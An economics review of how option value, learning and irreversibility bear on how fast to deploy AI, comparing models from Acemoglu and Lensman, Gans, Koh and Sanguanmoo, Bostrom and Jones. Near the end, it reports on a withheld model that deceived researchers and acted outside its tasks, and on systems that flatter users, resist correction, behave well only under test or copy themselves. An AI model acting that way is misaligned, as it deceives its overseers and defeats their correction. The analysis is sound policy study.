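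Climate change is harder to analyse because greenhouse gases accumulate, so today's emissions directly affect how much harm later emissions do. Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither version of Epstein's condition. They then adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, governments should cut emissions less now if they expect to learn more about the damage later. Future governments could make deep cuts if they learned the damage was serious and small ones if it was not, which makes early cuts less important.

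This result is most relevant to AI harms that grow gradually and later governments could still reduce, such as fraud. It gives little reason to postpone action against a sudden loss of control, because people might be unable to correct the mistake afterwards. Ulph and Ulph also asked how expected learning changes the best level of mitigation, and a lower level can still be well above zero.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined both kinds of irreversibility in one model. A government may want lower emissions in case the damage is permanent, or less investment in pollution control in case the money is wasted. According to Pindyck's summary of the results, faster learning calls for lower emissions now if the policy has no sunk costs, but can call for either higher or lower emissions if some costs are sunk. For AI, this favours safety measures that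 have other uses if the danger turns out to be small. For example, computing hardware bought for safety tests keeps much of its value, whereas a company cannot recover sales lost during a ban.

### Economic versions of the precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment and development. It holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. Under stronger versions, nobody may take an action until they can show that it is safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that such versions give no guidance, because precautions create risks too. A strict rule might forbid an AI system for diagnosing cancer because it could make mistakes, and also forbid banning it because patients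 could die without it.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, therefore defends a narrower rule, which calls for precautions against the worst outcomes when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons, two of them practical. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and brings benefits much later. Both are reasons to do cost-benefit analysis properly and act on it, and a government that already did so would not need extra caution for either reason. The third reason is that officials sometimes cannot assign probabilities at all, which raises the problems of ambiguity aversion and maximin.

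Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) gives a separate principle for irreversible harm, based on option value. Under this principle, regulators who know little about such a harm should be willing to pay for the option of preventing it later. This version at least suggests a limit on the cost. In the two-period example, the option is worth $2 billion more than immediate deployment, so a government should pay at most $2 billion for it.

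Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, has published an argument for applying precaution to AI. On this view, if a rule reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, adopting it is better than waiting until its costs and benefits are easier to measure. Option value supports adopting the rule early if the government can undo it more easily than companies can undo an AI deployment, and supports waiting if the rule would be harder to undo.

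In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) tested the precautionary principle mathematically. They imagined two societies that consume a product which may prove toxic, with damage that depends on total consumption over time. Both face the same risk, but only one expects scientists to learn more about it. They take the principle to mean that the society expecting to learn more should consume less now than the other.

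Two effects work against each other in the model. Better information lets people adjust their later consumption to the actual danger, so they expect to be better off and can afford to consume more now. It also makes their future less predictable, because they may receive very good or very bad news, and this encourages them to be careful. The second effect wins only if people are sufficiently prudent, meaning that they save enough extra when their future is less certain. The condition is

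P > 2A

where A = −v″/v′ measures aversion to risk, P = −v‴/v″ measures prudence, and v is wellbeing as a function of consumption. If the elasticity of marginal utility, η, is constant, A is η/c and P is (η + 1)/c, where c is consumption. The condition then reduces to η < 1.

Stern, Nordhaus, and Freeman and Groom all based their discount rates on values of η from 1 to 2. The two effects cancel exactly when η is 1. When η is higher, expecting better science is a reason to take fewer precautions now, unless irreversibility changes the result.

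Gollier and colleagues gave a numerical example in which people could not remove the toxic product once they had used it. With η at 0.5, good information cut the best initial consumption from 10 units to 4 if people could remove the product, and to less than 2 if they could not. With η at 1, information lowered the best initial consumption only once it was good enough that people might want to remove some of the product but could not. With η at 2, the effect of irreversibility opposed the other effects, and better information could raise or lower consumption.

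Narain and colleagues object that P > 2A is sufficient for caution but not necessary, so learning can still justify more caution when the condition fails. They consider the real exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. Their later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, identifies one exception, which arises when people are very reluctant to accept lower consumption in one period in return for more in another. In standard models this reluctance is the same as a high η, so the two sides partly agree about when the argument for caution is weakest, but they disagree more about how often that happens.

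Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that option value alone is a weak economic basis for the precautionary principle, because other effects can outweigh it. They are addressing the claim that expected scientific progress justifies stronger action now. Strong precautions may still be worth their cost on the evidence already available.

Companies may not choose precaution even when it is worthwhile for society. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) explains why a competitive economy is unlikely to produce precautionary policies. Suppose the company that owns the AI system receives half the system's benefits and would have to pay $10 billion of the $60 billion harm. By waiting, it would give up $5 billion of revenue in the first period to avoid an expected payment of $2 billion, so it deploys immediately, although society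 would gain from waiting. Waiting would be worthwhile for the company only if the law held it liable for more than $25 billion. Even that might not be enough if a rival could take its customers in the meantime.

Governments can correct this with liability or regulation. But Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that governments can also use precaution as an excuse for protectionism, and that interest groups can take advantage of missing evidence. For instance, an established AI company could call for years of tests on a competitor's new system while continuing to sell its own.

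## Models of how fast to deploy AI when harm cannot be undone

The two-period example used quasi-option value to decide whether to release an AI system now or later. In practice, AI spreads over many years and through thousands of companies, and people learn about it along the way. Three sets of economic models examine how fast AI should be deployed under these conditions. All of them allow for irreversible deployment, but their policy implications differ because they make different assumptions about how society learns whether AI is dangerous.

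### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, such as banking, farming and schools. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology has seriously harmful uses, a disaster eventually reveals them, and every sector still using it suffers damage from then on. Some sectors can return to the old technology, but others cannot. Secondary schools, for example, might be unable to stop students using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

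Society learns about the risk just by waiting. Suppose people initially see a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, and a harmful technology would cause a disaster after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, they would put the chance that the technology is harmful at about 8 percent.

A sector should switch when its extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

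Q_N − Q_O > μλz [Q_O / (r − g_O) + (D − 1) Q_N / (r − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's yearly outputs with the new and old technologies, which grow at rates g_N and g_O. μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly chance that a harmful technology causes its disaster, and z is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. D is the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's output with the new technology, and r is the discount rate. The first term in the brackets is the present value of the old technology's output, which the sector loses if it cannot switch back. The second is the present value of the damage, minus what the new technology still produces.

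Sectors where AI could do little damage should switch first, and the more dangerous ones should wait until μ has fallen further. Adoption across the economy is therefore gradual, although each sector switches all at once. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the discount rate is 4 percent, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, damage ranges from one to five times output, and half the sectors using AI cannot switch back. Their formula gives the following results if no disaster has happened:

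| Year | Chance that AI is harmful | Sectors using AI if it grows by 2.6% a year | Sectors using AI if it grows by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After roughly the first two decades, society should adopt the faster-growing technology more slowly, because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. Better language models, for example, write more convincing disinformation. The discount rate r magnifies the effect. A permanent loss that grows at the rate g_N has a present value of 1/(r − g_N) times its first year's amount, which is about 71 times that amount with growth of 2.6 percent and 500 times with growth of 3.8 percent. The benefits of a safe technology grow too, but a short delay gives up only a few years of them, while a sector that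 cannot reverse its adoption of a harmful technology bears the losses permanently.

A higher discount rate therefore favours faster adoption. Raising the rate from 4 to 5 percent reduces the discounted losses from the faster-growing technology from 500 years' worth to 83, and the time by which every sector should have adopted it falls from about 59 years to 32.

This sensitivity to growth comes partly from a simplification. People in the model value an extra dollar equally however rich they are, so growth has no effect on the discount rate. Under the Ramsey rule, if consumption grew as fast as the technology, the gap would be

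r − g = ρ + (η − 1)g

The present value of a growing loss no longer depends on the growth rate when η is 1, and it falls with faster growth when η is above 1. This greatly weakens the argument for adopting a faster-growing technology more slowly. However, people who value extra dollars less as they get richer also dislike risk, which is a separate reason for caution. The model also requires the discount rate to exceed the technology's growth rate, so with a discount rate of 4 percent it cannot be used for an AI boom with growth of 20 or 30 percent a year.

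Faster growth also justifies faster adoption if the damage is smaller than the output the technology still produces. The same is true if the damage stays constant while the technology improves, as Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) explains. Constant damage is plausible for some job losses, but less so for cyberattacks, which become more dangerous as AI gets better at finding weaknesses.

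Companies adopt AI too early because other people bear part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, a company counts only the square root of the damage, so if the damage would be four times its output, the company acts as if it were only twice its output. With technology growth of 2.6 percent, such a company switches to AI in about year 29, roughly eleven years too soon. A tax equal to the expected damage that the company ignores would correct this. It would start at about 71 percent of the company's output with AI and fall to about 30 percent by year 20, as people became more confident that AI was safe.

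A single tax rate for all sectors would not always work, because companies may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform would adopt AI early when society would want it to adopt late. For such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

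### Gans: learning by use

A decade without observed harm is reassuring only if any danger would have shown up in that time. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn just as much about AI's harms when no sector uses AI as when all of them do. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which people can discover harm only by using the technology.

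His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of users who have it. A release to half the users therefore misses the harm half the time. Suppose that AI yields $10 billion in each period if everyone uses it, and a harmful system also does $30 billion of damage in each. Without discounting, the best releases in the first period are:

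| Chance that AI is harmful | If society learns nothing | If use reveals harm and release is reversible | If use reveals harm and release is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Everyone | Everyone | 75% of users |
| 35% | Nobody | Everyone | 46% of users |
| 60% | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

In the second row, releasing the system to everyone loses $0.5 billion in expectation in the first period, but it shows whether the system is safe. There is a 65 percent chance that it is safe and yields another $10 billion, so the expected total gain is $6 billion. A regulator who held the system back for another period would learn nothing and face the same choice again.

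If nobody can reverse the release, the regulator cannot protect existing users after bad news. Releasing the system to everyone loses $1 billion over the two periods. Releasing it to 46 percent of users gains about $1 billion, because the regulator can still protect the rest. Learning by use thus makes an optimistic regulator more cautious when deployment is irreversible, but gives a moderately pessimistic one a reason to start.

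The trial includes nearly half of all users because the model assumes that the last thousand users teach as much as the first thousand. If early users find most of the faults, a much smaller trial would be enough, as in the earlier two-period example where a tenth of users revealed the truth. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that society can find harms while it can still limit them.

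Gans's argument applies best to harms that depend on how people respond to AI. Laboratory tests might show that AI makes school essays harder to assess and demotivates students, but miss the benefits of personal tutoring that appear after several years. A social media algorithm could also pass a laboratory test and cause harm only once millions of people use it. Laboratory results are more reliable for things that behave the same way in the real world, as building materials usually do.

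Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work for general readers, concludes that a pause in which nobody learns anything makes sense only for a society that is already very worried. This leaves out that a pause can also be used to build defences. Gans considers such defences separately, including better cybersecurity and tamper-proof archives of historical records. Because they reduce the damage from a harmful system, they also reduce the need to rush deployment to learn about it.

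Gans also recommends funding a variety of AI designs. A regulator who discovers that the dominant design is harmful can do little if no alternative is ready. He points to nuclear power, where early choices based on military needs locked the industry into its designs, although others might have been safer and more efficient. Funding alternatives would make it cheaper to switch designs later, even if companies never used most of them.

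### Koh and Sanguanmoo: a speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning about a technology both by using it and by waiting. A company gradually scales up the technology, for instance by adding users or training larger models, and cannot scale it back down. Scaling up reveals some dangers but risks making them permanent. The company can also wait to learn about other dangers, such as side effects that take years to appear, but this postpones the benefits.

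In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company may know more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks, either because it bears less of the harm or because it gets an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator does not know what the company has learned or exactly how it weighs risk. They look for the rule that gives society the best result in the worst case, across everything the company might know and want.

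The answer is an adaptive speed limit: a maximum scale that the regulator sets each period based on its own information, and raises faster when the evidence is reassuring. Below the maximum, the company chooses its own scale, and the regulator neither taxes nor subsidises further scaling. This extends the adaptive limit in the earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), where people learned only by scaling up.

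An example shows why the rule works. Suppose the company and society would each gain 10 from the next increase in scale if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, the company would lose 20 and society would lose 50. The company wants to go ahead if it thinks the chance of danger is below 33 percent, but society would benefit on average only if that chance is below 17 percent.

If the company privately learns that the chance of harm is 50 percent, it stops, and society would agree. Anything bad enough to stop the company would also stop a more cautious regulator, so below the limit the regulator can safely let the company use its private knowledge. But when the company wants to go beyond the limit, its estimate might be 5 percent, in which case society would agree, or 25 percent, in which case it would not. The regulator cannot tell which, and the company has an incentive to claim 5 percent.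 A firm limit protects society if the estimate is actually 25 percent.

The rule guarantees that society does at least as well as if the regulator controlled the technology directly using only its own information. No rule can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing the regulator does not. A tax cannot guarantee this, because the regulator might overestimate how much of the harm the company bears and set the tax too low. Without a firm limit, the worst-case loss can be unbounded if harm increases much faster than benefits as the technology scales up.

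The danger comes when a company has become slightly more confident, a state Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". This happens naturally when harm comes in rare disasters, because every month without one makes the company more confident. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has argued that releasing AI systems gradually and learning from experience is the best way to make them safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo respond that partial learning can be worse than none if it gives a risk-tolerant company just enough confidence to continue.

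The adaptive limit is also the only rule with this worst-case guarantee that a regulator would keep to without a binding commitment. If the company stops before the limit, the regulator can infer that the news is bad and has no reason to subsidize it to continue. If the company reaches the limit, it may still be only weakly optimistic, so the regulator has no reason to let it go further without new evidence. Other rules with the same guarantee reward the company for continuing at some point. When that point came, the regulator would want to cancel the reward and see whether the company stopped without it.

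This result holds only if the regulator continues to pursue society's interests, so it does not cover a minister who raises the limit because a company lobbies her or a rival country is moving faster. The guarantee also depends on how good the regulator's information is. A regulator with no technical staff may still set the limit far too high or far too low.

Existing policies follow a similar pattern. Drug companies test a new medicine on progressively larger groups and must stop if early results are bad. Since 2016, British financial regulators have let companies try new products on a limited number of customers. Some regulators have come to promote the companies they selected for such schemes. Koh and Sanguanmoo's analysis offers a reason to avoid this, because a company rewarded for scaling up will give less attention to bad news.

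In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems was premature, because more powerful systems have since not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a lot. The first reason is weaker than the second because, by their own account of weak optimism, several years without a disaster are limited evidence of safety when the feared harm is rare and extreme.

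### Which harms society can learn about safely

| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans | Koh and Sanguanmoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What society learns | Whether AI will cause a disaster | Whether AI is harmful | Whether AI is beneficial or dangerous |
| How it learns | By waiting | Mainly by use | By scaling up and by waiting |
| What is irreversible | Some sectors' use of AI after a disaster | All releases or none, depending on the case | Every increase in scale |
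| Who knows more | Nobody | Nobody | Possibly the company |
| Recommended policy | Gradual adoption, with taxes or temporary bans in dangerous sectors | Faster release if reversible, and often a partial release if not | A limit on scale that rises with the evidence |

The choice between these policies depends on the type of harm. Effects on jobs are close to Gans's reversible case. They appear in employment data only after companies use AI, they usually build up over months or years, and governments can respond with retraining or income support. Workers may still suffer lasting losses, but governments can still adopt a better policy after a bad year.

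Everyday misuse, such as fraud, also becomes visible mainly once people use a model, because criminals find methods that testers didn't think of. Each case does limited damage and helps banks or AI companies block the next one. Learning from use is not acceptable for the worst kinds of misuse, such as making a virus, because a single case could cause a pandemic. Specialists can test much of a model's ability to help make a virus before release.

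Learning by use is hardest when the risk is loss of control. If an AI system is capable enough to resist correction, the first clear evidence from deployment could come too late to act on. Society would have to learn instead from tests before release, experiments on weaker systems and closely supervised trials. But a system might behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Nick Bostrom has modelled how long such testing should continue.

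Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either release a system at once or test it in a controlled setting and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome for society, but taxes do not, because the regulator cannot see what developers believe about the risks. For loss of control, the proposal works only if the system cannot escape the controlled setting.

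A rule that adapts to experience is therefore not enough on its own for extreme risks. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, but also recommends that regulators identify extreme risks separately and use scenarios to plan for them before they appear.

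### Have companies withdrawn AI systems?

Companies can quickly withdraw systems that run on their own servers. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update within days because the update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company's main tests before release had missed the problem, but users noticed it almost immediately. Gans's model addresses this kind of harm, and the release was reversible in the sense the model requires, although nobody could undo the bad advice that some users had already received.

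Withdrawal becomes harder once people depend on a system. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced a newer model. Many users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. It did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI was only replacing an old product, and would presumably have refused to restore it if lives had been at stake. But the episode suggests that z, the chance of getting stuck, rises with the number of people who have built habits or businesses around a system.

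When a model's weights are public, its developer can shut down its own service but can't recall copies that people have downloaded. In November 2025, Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, after a US senator complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. People who had already downloaded Gemma could still use it, so z is close to 1 for open-weight models.

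Companies have also held models back before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its safety standards (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

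This is evidence that tests before release can reveal some early signs of loss of control, and that a company will sometimes give up sales because of them. It is little help in estimating how many dangerous traits such tests miss. The commercial cost was probably limited, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other new models earlier in September, as Gangwar notes. A company with nothing else new to sell might decide differently, which is a reason for Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator to set the limit rather than leave it to the company.

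A regulator could allow hosted systems sooner than published weights, because hosted systems are much easier to withdraw. Hosted use would reveal many everyday harms while the developer could still switch the model off, and the developer could publish the weights later if the results were good. This sequence would offer little protection against a system able to copy itself to other computers, because switching off the original would not stop the copies.

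## What is lost by delaying AI

When a regulator delays an AI system, some of the people the system could have helped die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) uses this figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to argue against long delays. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about six million more deaths. The loss from delay therefore depends mainly on how much AI would lengthen or improve lives, and on whose lives the evaluation counts.

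### If future people count fully

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier made the best-known case for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, even though every second of delay forgoes trillions of potential lives if humanity can one day settle other galaxies. Extinction would lose all of that potential, while a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of it, because galaxies last for billions of years.

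Suppose the future would last a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of it, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in 100 million.

These numbers hold only if a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. If pure time preference (ρ) is 0.5 percent, each year of delay lowers the present value of the future by about 0.5 percent, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies only about two years of delay. The delay must also lower the risk, which is hard to show when the required reduction is one in 100 million.

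### If only people alive today count

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves out future generations and considers what would be best for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to surgery that may kill the patient but treats a disease that is otherwise fatal.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

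(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. To allow for the quality of life as well, Bostrom uses the condition

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these highest tolerable risks:

| Quality of life after AI | Life expectancy rises to 1,400 years | Life expectancy rises to 60 years |
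|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The thresholds compare launching now with never launching. Even someone who accepted the 97 percent figure would be foolish to launch at that risk if another year of safety research could greatly reduce it.

### How long to wait

Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk of dying from an AI launch by a constant percentage each year. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die of ordinary causes during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, which is also a loss of 2 points. The gain and loss almost balance, and the best delay is only eight months.

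| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety research makes slow to moderate progress. If there is hardly any progress, waiting achieves little, and if progress is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay as 14.3 years, but its formula yields 31.4.

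Including pure time preference, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + s)

where s is the yearly rate at which safety work lowers the risk. This version assumes that AI makes life longer but no better. A higher ρ lowers p*, so people should wait longer. Most of the extra centuries are far away, and discounting shrinks them to very little, while the years that a failed launch would take from people begin immediately.

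The effect reverses if life after AI would be much better. People would then gain from the first day after a successful launch, and impatient people dislike postponing that gain. For a risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formulas give these best delays:

| Quality of life after AI | No discounting | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
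| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

Making the future more attractive has a limited effect on how early a launch is justified. At 3 percent, even an infinitely good life after AI would not justify launching until the risk had fallen to about 34 percent, because people who want to reach that life also want the launch to succeed.

### Pausing late and testing during the pause

The pace of safety research probably varies. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which results will carry over. Once they have it, they can study it directly and use it in their research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

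Suppose six months of work on the finished system would cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent, after which the risk would fall each year by only a twentieth of its remaining level. The six-month pause would remove 10 points of risk while about 1.25 percent of people die. Another year would remove only half a point while 2.5 percent die, so the best policy in this case is to pause for six months and then launch.

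In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is even worth speeding up earlier development to start the productive pause sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on a late burst of safety progress, for which he has no data. Following it would be dangerous if developers hurried towards the finished system and competition then prevented them from pausing.

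Bostrom also models safety tests that reveal how dangerous the system is. At the start, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, so it averages 50 percent. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk. One pass lowers the average estimate to about 20 percent, and one failure raises it to about 80 percent. Such crude tests cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they often identify very dangerous systems.

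Testing lets developers replace a fixed launch date with a rule to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails. In Bostrom's results, this sometimes shortens the expected delay and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The gain comes from learning before making an irreversible choice, so it disappears if the people in charge would launch whatever the result. Bostrom's model does not account for systems that behave well only during tests.

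The effects of a pause also depend on how it comes about. If a leading developer pauses, the pause ends when its competitors catch up. Bostrom thinks a government ban is more likely to outlast its purpose or push development into military programmes, and a global ban could become permanent. If chip production continues during a pause, computing power accumulates, so progress afterwards could be more sudden. Because of such complications, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

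### Longer lives, unequal stakes and future generations

The 97 percent figure comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400 years of life. If AI added only five years to the average person's remaining 40, the highest tolerable risk would be 11 percent.

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would bring such long lives, even if it obeyed its developers. Suppose a successful launch has a 10 percent chance of doing so and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40. Life expectancy after a successful launch would still average 176 years, and the tolerable risk would be 77 percent. But this average depends on the 10 percent chance that people live for more than a millennium. Discounting at 3 percent lowers the tolerable risk to about 7 percent.

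Multiplying years by probabilities also ignores how cautious most people are. As Bostrom acknowledges, few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He adjusts for this using health economists' estimates of how quickly extra years lose value. On his central estimate, the 97 percent threshold falls only to about 93 percent. However, the health economists' estimates come from asking people about ordinary illness, so they may not apply to lifespans of 1,400 years.

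People also differ widely from the average of 40 years left to live. At a 3 percent discount rate, an old person with about 10 years left would accept a risk of up to 76 percent rather than never have superintelligence, while a young person with about 60 years left would accept only up to 34 percent. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the old person should want a launch today, and the young person should want to wait about six years. A launch that suits the average person could therefore be a bad gamble for most children.

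Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Assuming that years beyond about 70 add little to a life would lengthen it, but he rejects that assumption, partly because superintelligence could remove the illnesses that make old age hard. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but it doesn't show how much risk they would impose on their grandchildren to get more.

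Including future people can make the best delay much longer, even if they are given far less weight than in *Astronomical Waste*. Suppose future generations together are worth as much as the long lives that people alive today could gain, and that extinction would harm those generations but delay would not. In the example with a 20 percent risk, the best delay then rises from eight months to about seven years. Bostrom left this perspective for later work, so his results are best read as the case for speed on behalf of people now living.

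### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

Longer life is only one possible benefit of AI. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) first considers how much extinction risk society should accept in return for higher incomes. The calculations below come from the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023).

In the simpler of his two models, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year that people use it, with a hazard rate h, the yearly chance of extinction. They should continue as long as

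h × v < g

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at 6 for Americans today, based on a year of life worth about $250,000 and consumption of about $40,000. With h at 1 percent, the expected loss from another year of AI is 6 percent of a year's consumption, less than the 10 percent gain, so people should start. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

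How long people should use AI depends on the elasticity of marginal utility, η. If η is 1, the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, v, rises so slowly with income that people should use AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer but face a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent. If the annual extinction risk, h, is 2 percent instead of 1, then for either value of η they should never start.

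Jones's second model treats extinction as a single risk at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
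| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much someone consumes. A person who already lives comfortably is fairly close to that limit, so even infinite consumption would justify little extra risk. Longer life has no such limit in the model because each additional year adds value.

Giving more weight to the future can either raise or lower the tolerable risk. With η at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not lengthen lives, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI doubles their length. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population permanently grow faster, and the low discount rate gives enormous weight to those additional people. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year, the limit is 50 percent. Someone who does not think a larger population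 makes the world better should disregard much of this effect.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people. He notes that many consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. His model does not include safety research, so waiting has no value in it. Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow for pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and a corrected version of his code shows that some pauses are worthwhile.

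### From 97 percent to 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner make a similar comparison and reach a far stricter answer. A planner who discounts wellbeing at 3 percent a year chooses between safe growth of 1.75 percent and an AI takeover that either brings growth of 30 percent or immediately kills everyone. With η at 1.5, the takeover is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. The limit is 45 percent with η at 1 and about 0.001 percent with η at 2.

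Under Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions, even the planner with η at 1 would postpone the boom by up to about eight years to remove a 10 percent risk of extinction.

The 0.28 percent figure depends on how the model values life as well as on η. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At American consumption of $56,000 a year, the minimum would be just over one dollar a year. With η at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the planner would tolerate a risk of about 16 percent.

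The table below changes the assumptions one at a time to get from Bostrom's figure to theirs. Each row keeps the changes above it.

| Change in assumptions | Highest tolerable risk |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's comparison of 40 years with 1,400 | 97% |
| Discount future wellbeing at 3% a year | 44% |
| Add AI growth of 30% instead of 1.75%, with η at 1.5 and Jones's value of life | 54% |
| Assume that AI does not lengthen lives | 16% |
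| Raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 430 years of consumption | 0.27% |
| Ignore ordinary deaths, as Growiec and Prettner do | 0.28% |

Spectacular growth adds only 10 percentage points. Discounting and the removal of life extension account for most of the fall in tolerable risk from 97 to 16 percent, and the very high value of life accounts for nearly all of the rest. The tolerable risk also depends on η, and in the fourth row it would be 45 percent with η at 1 and 9 percent with η at 2.

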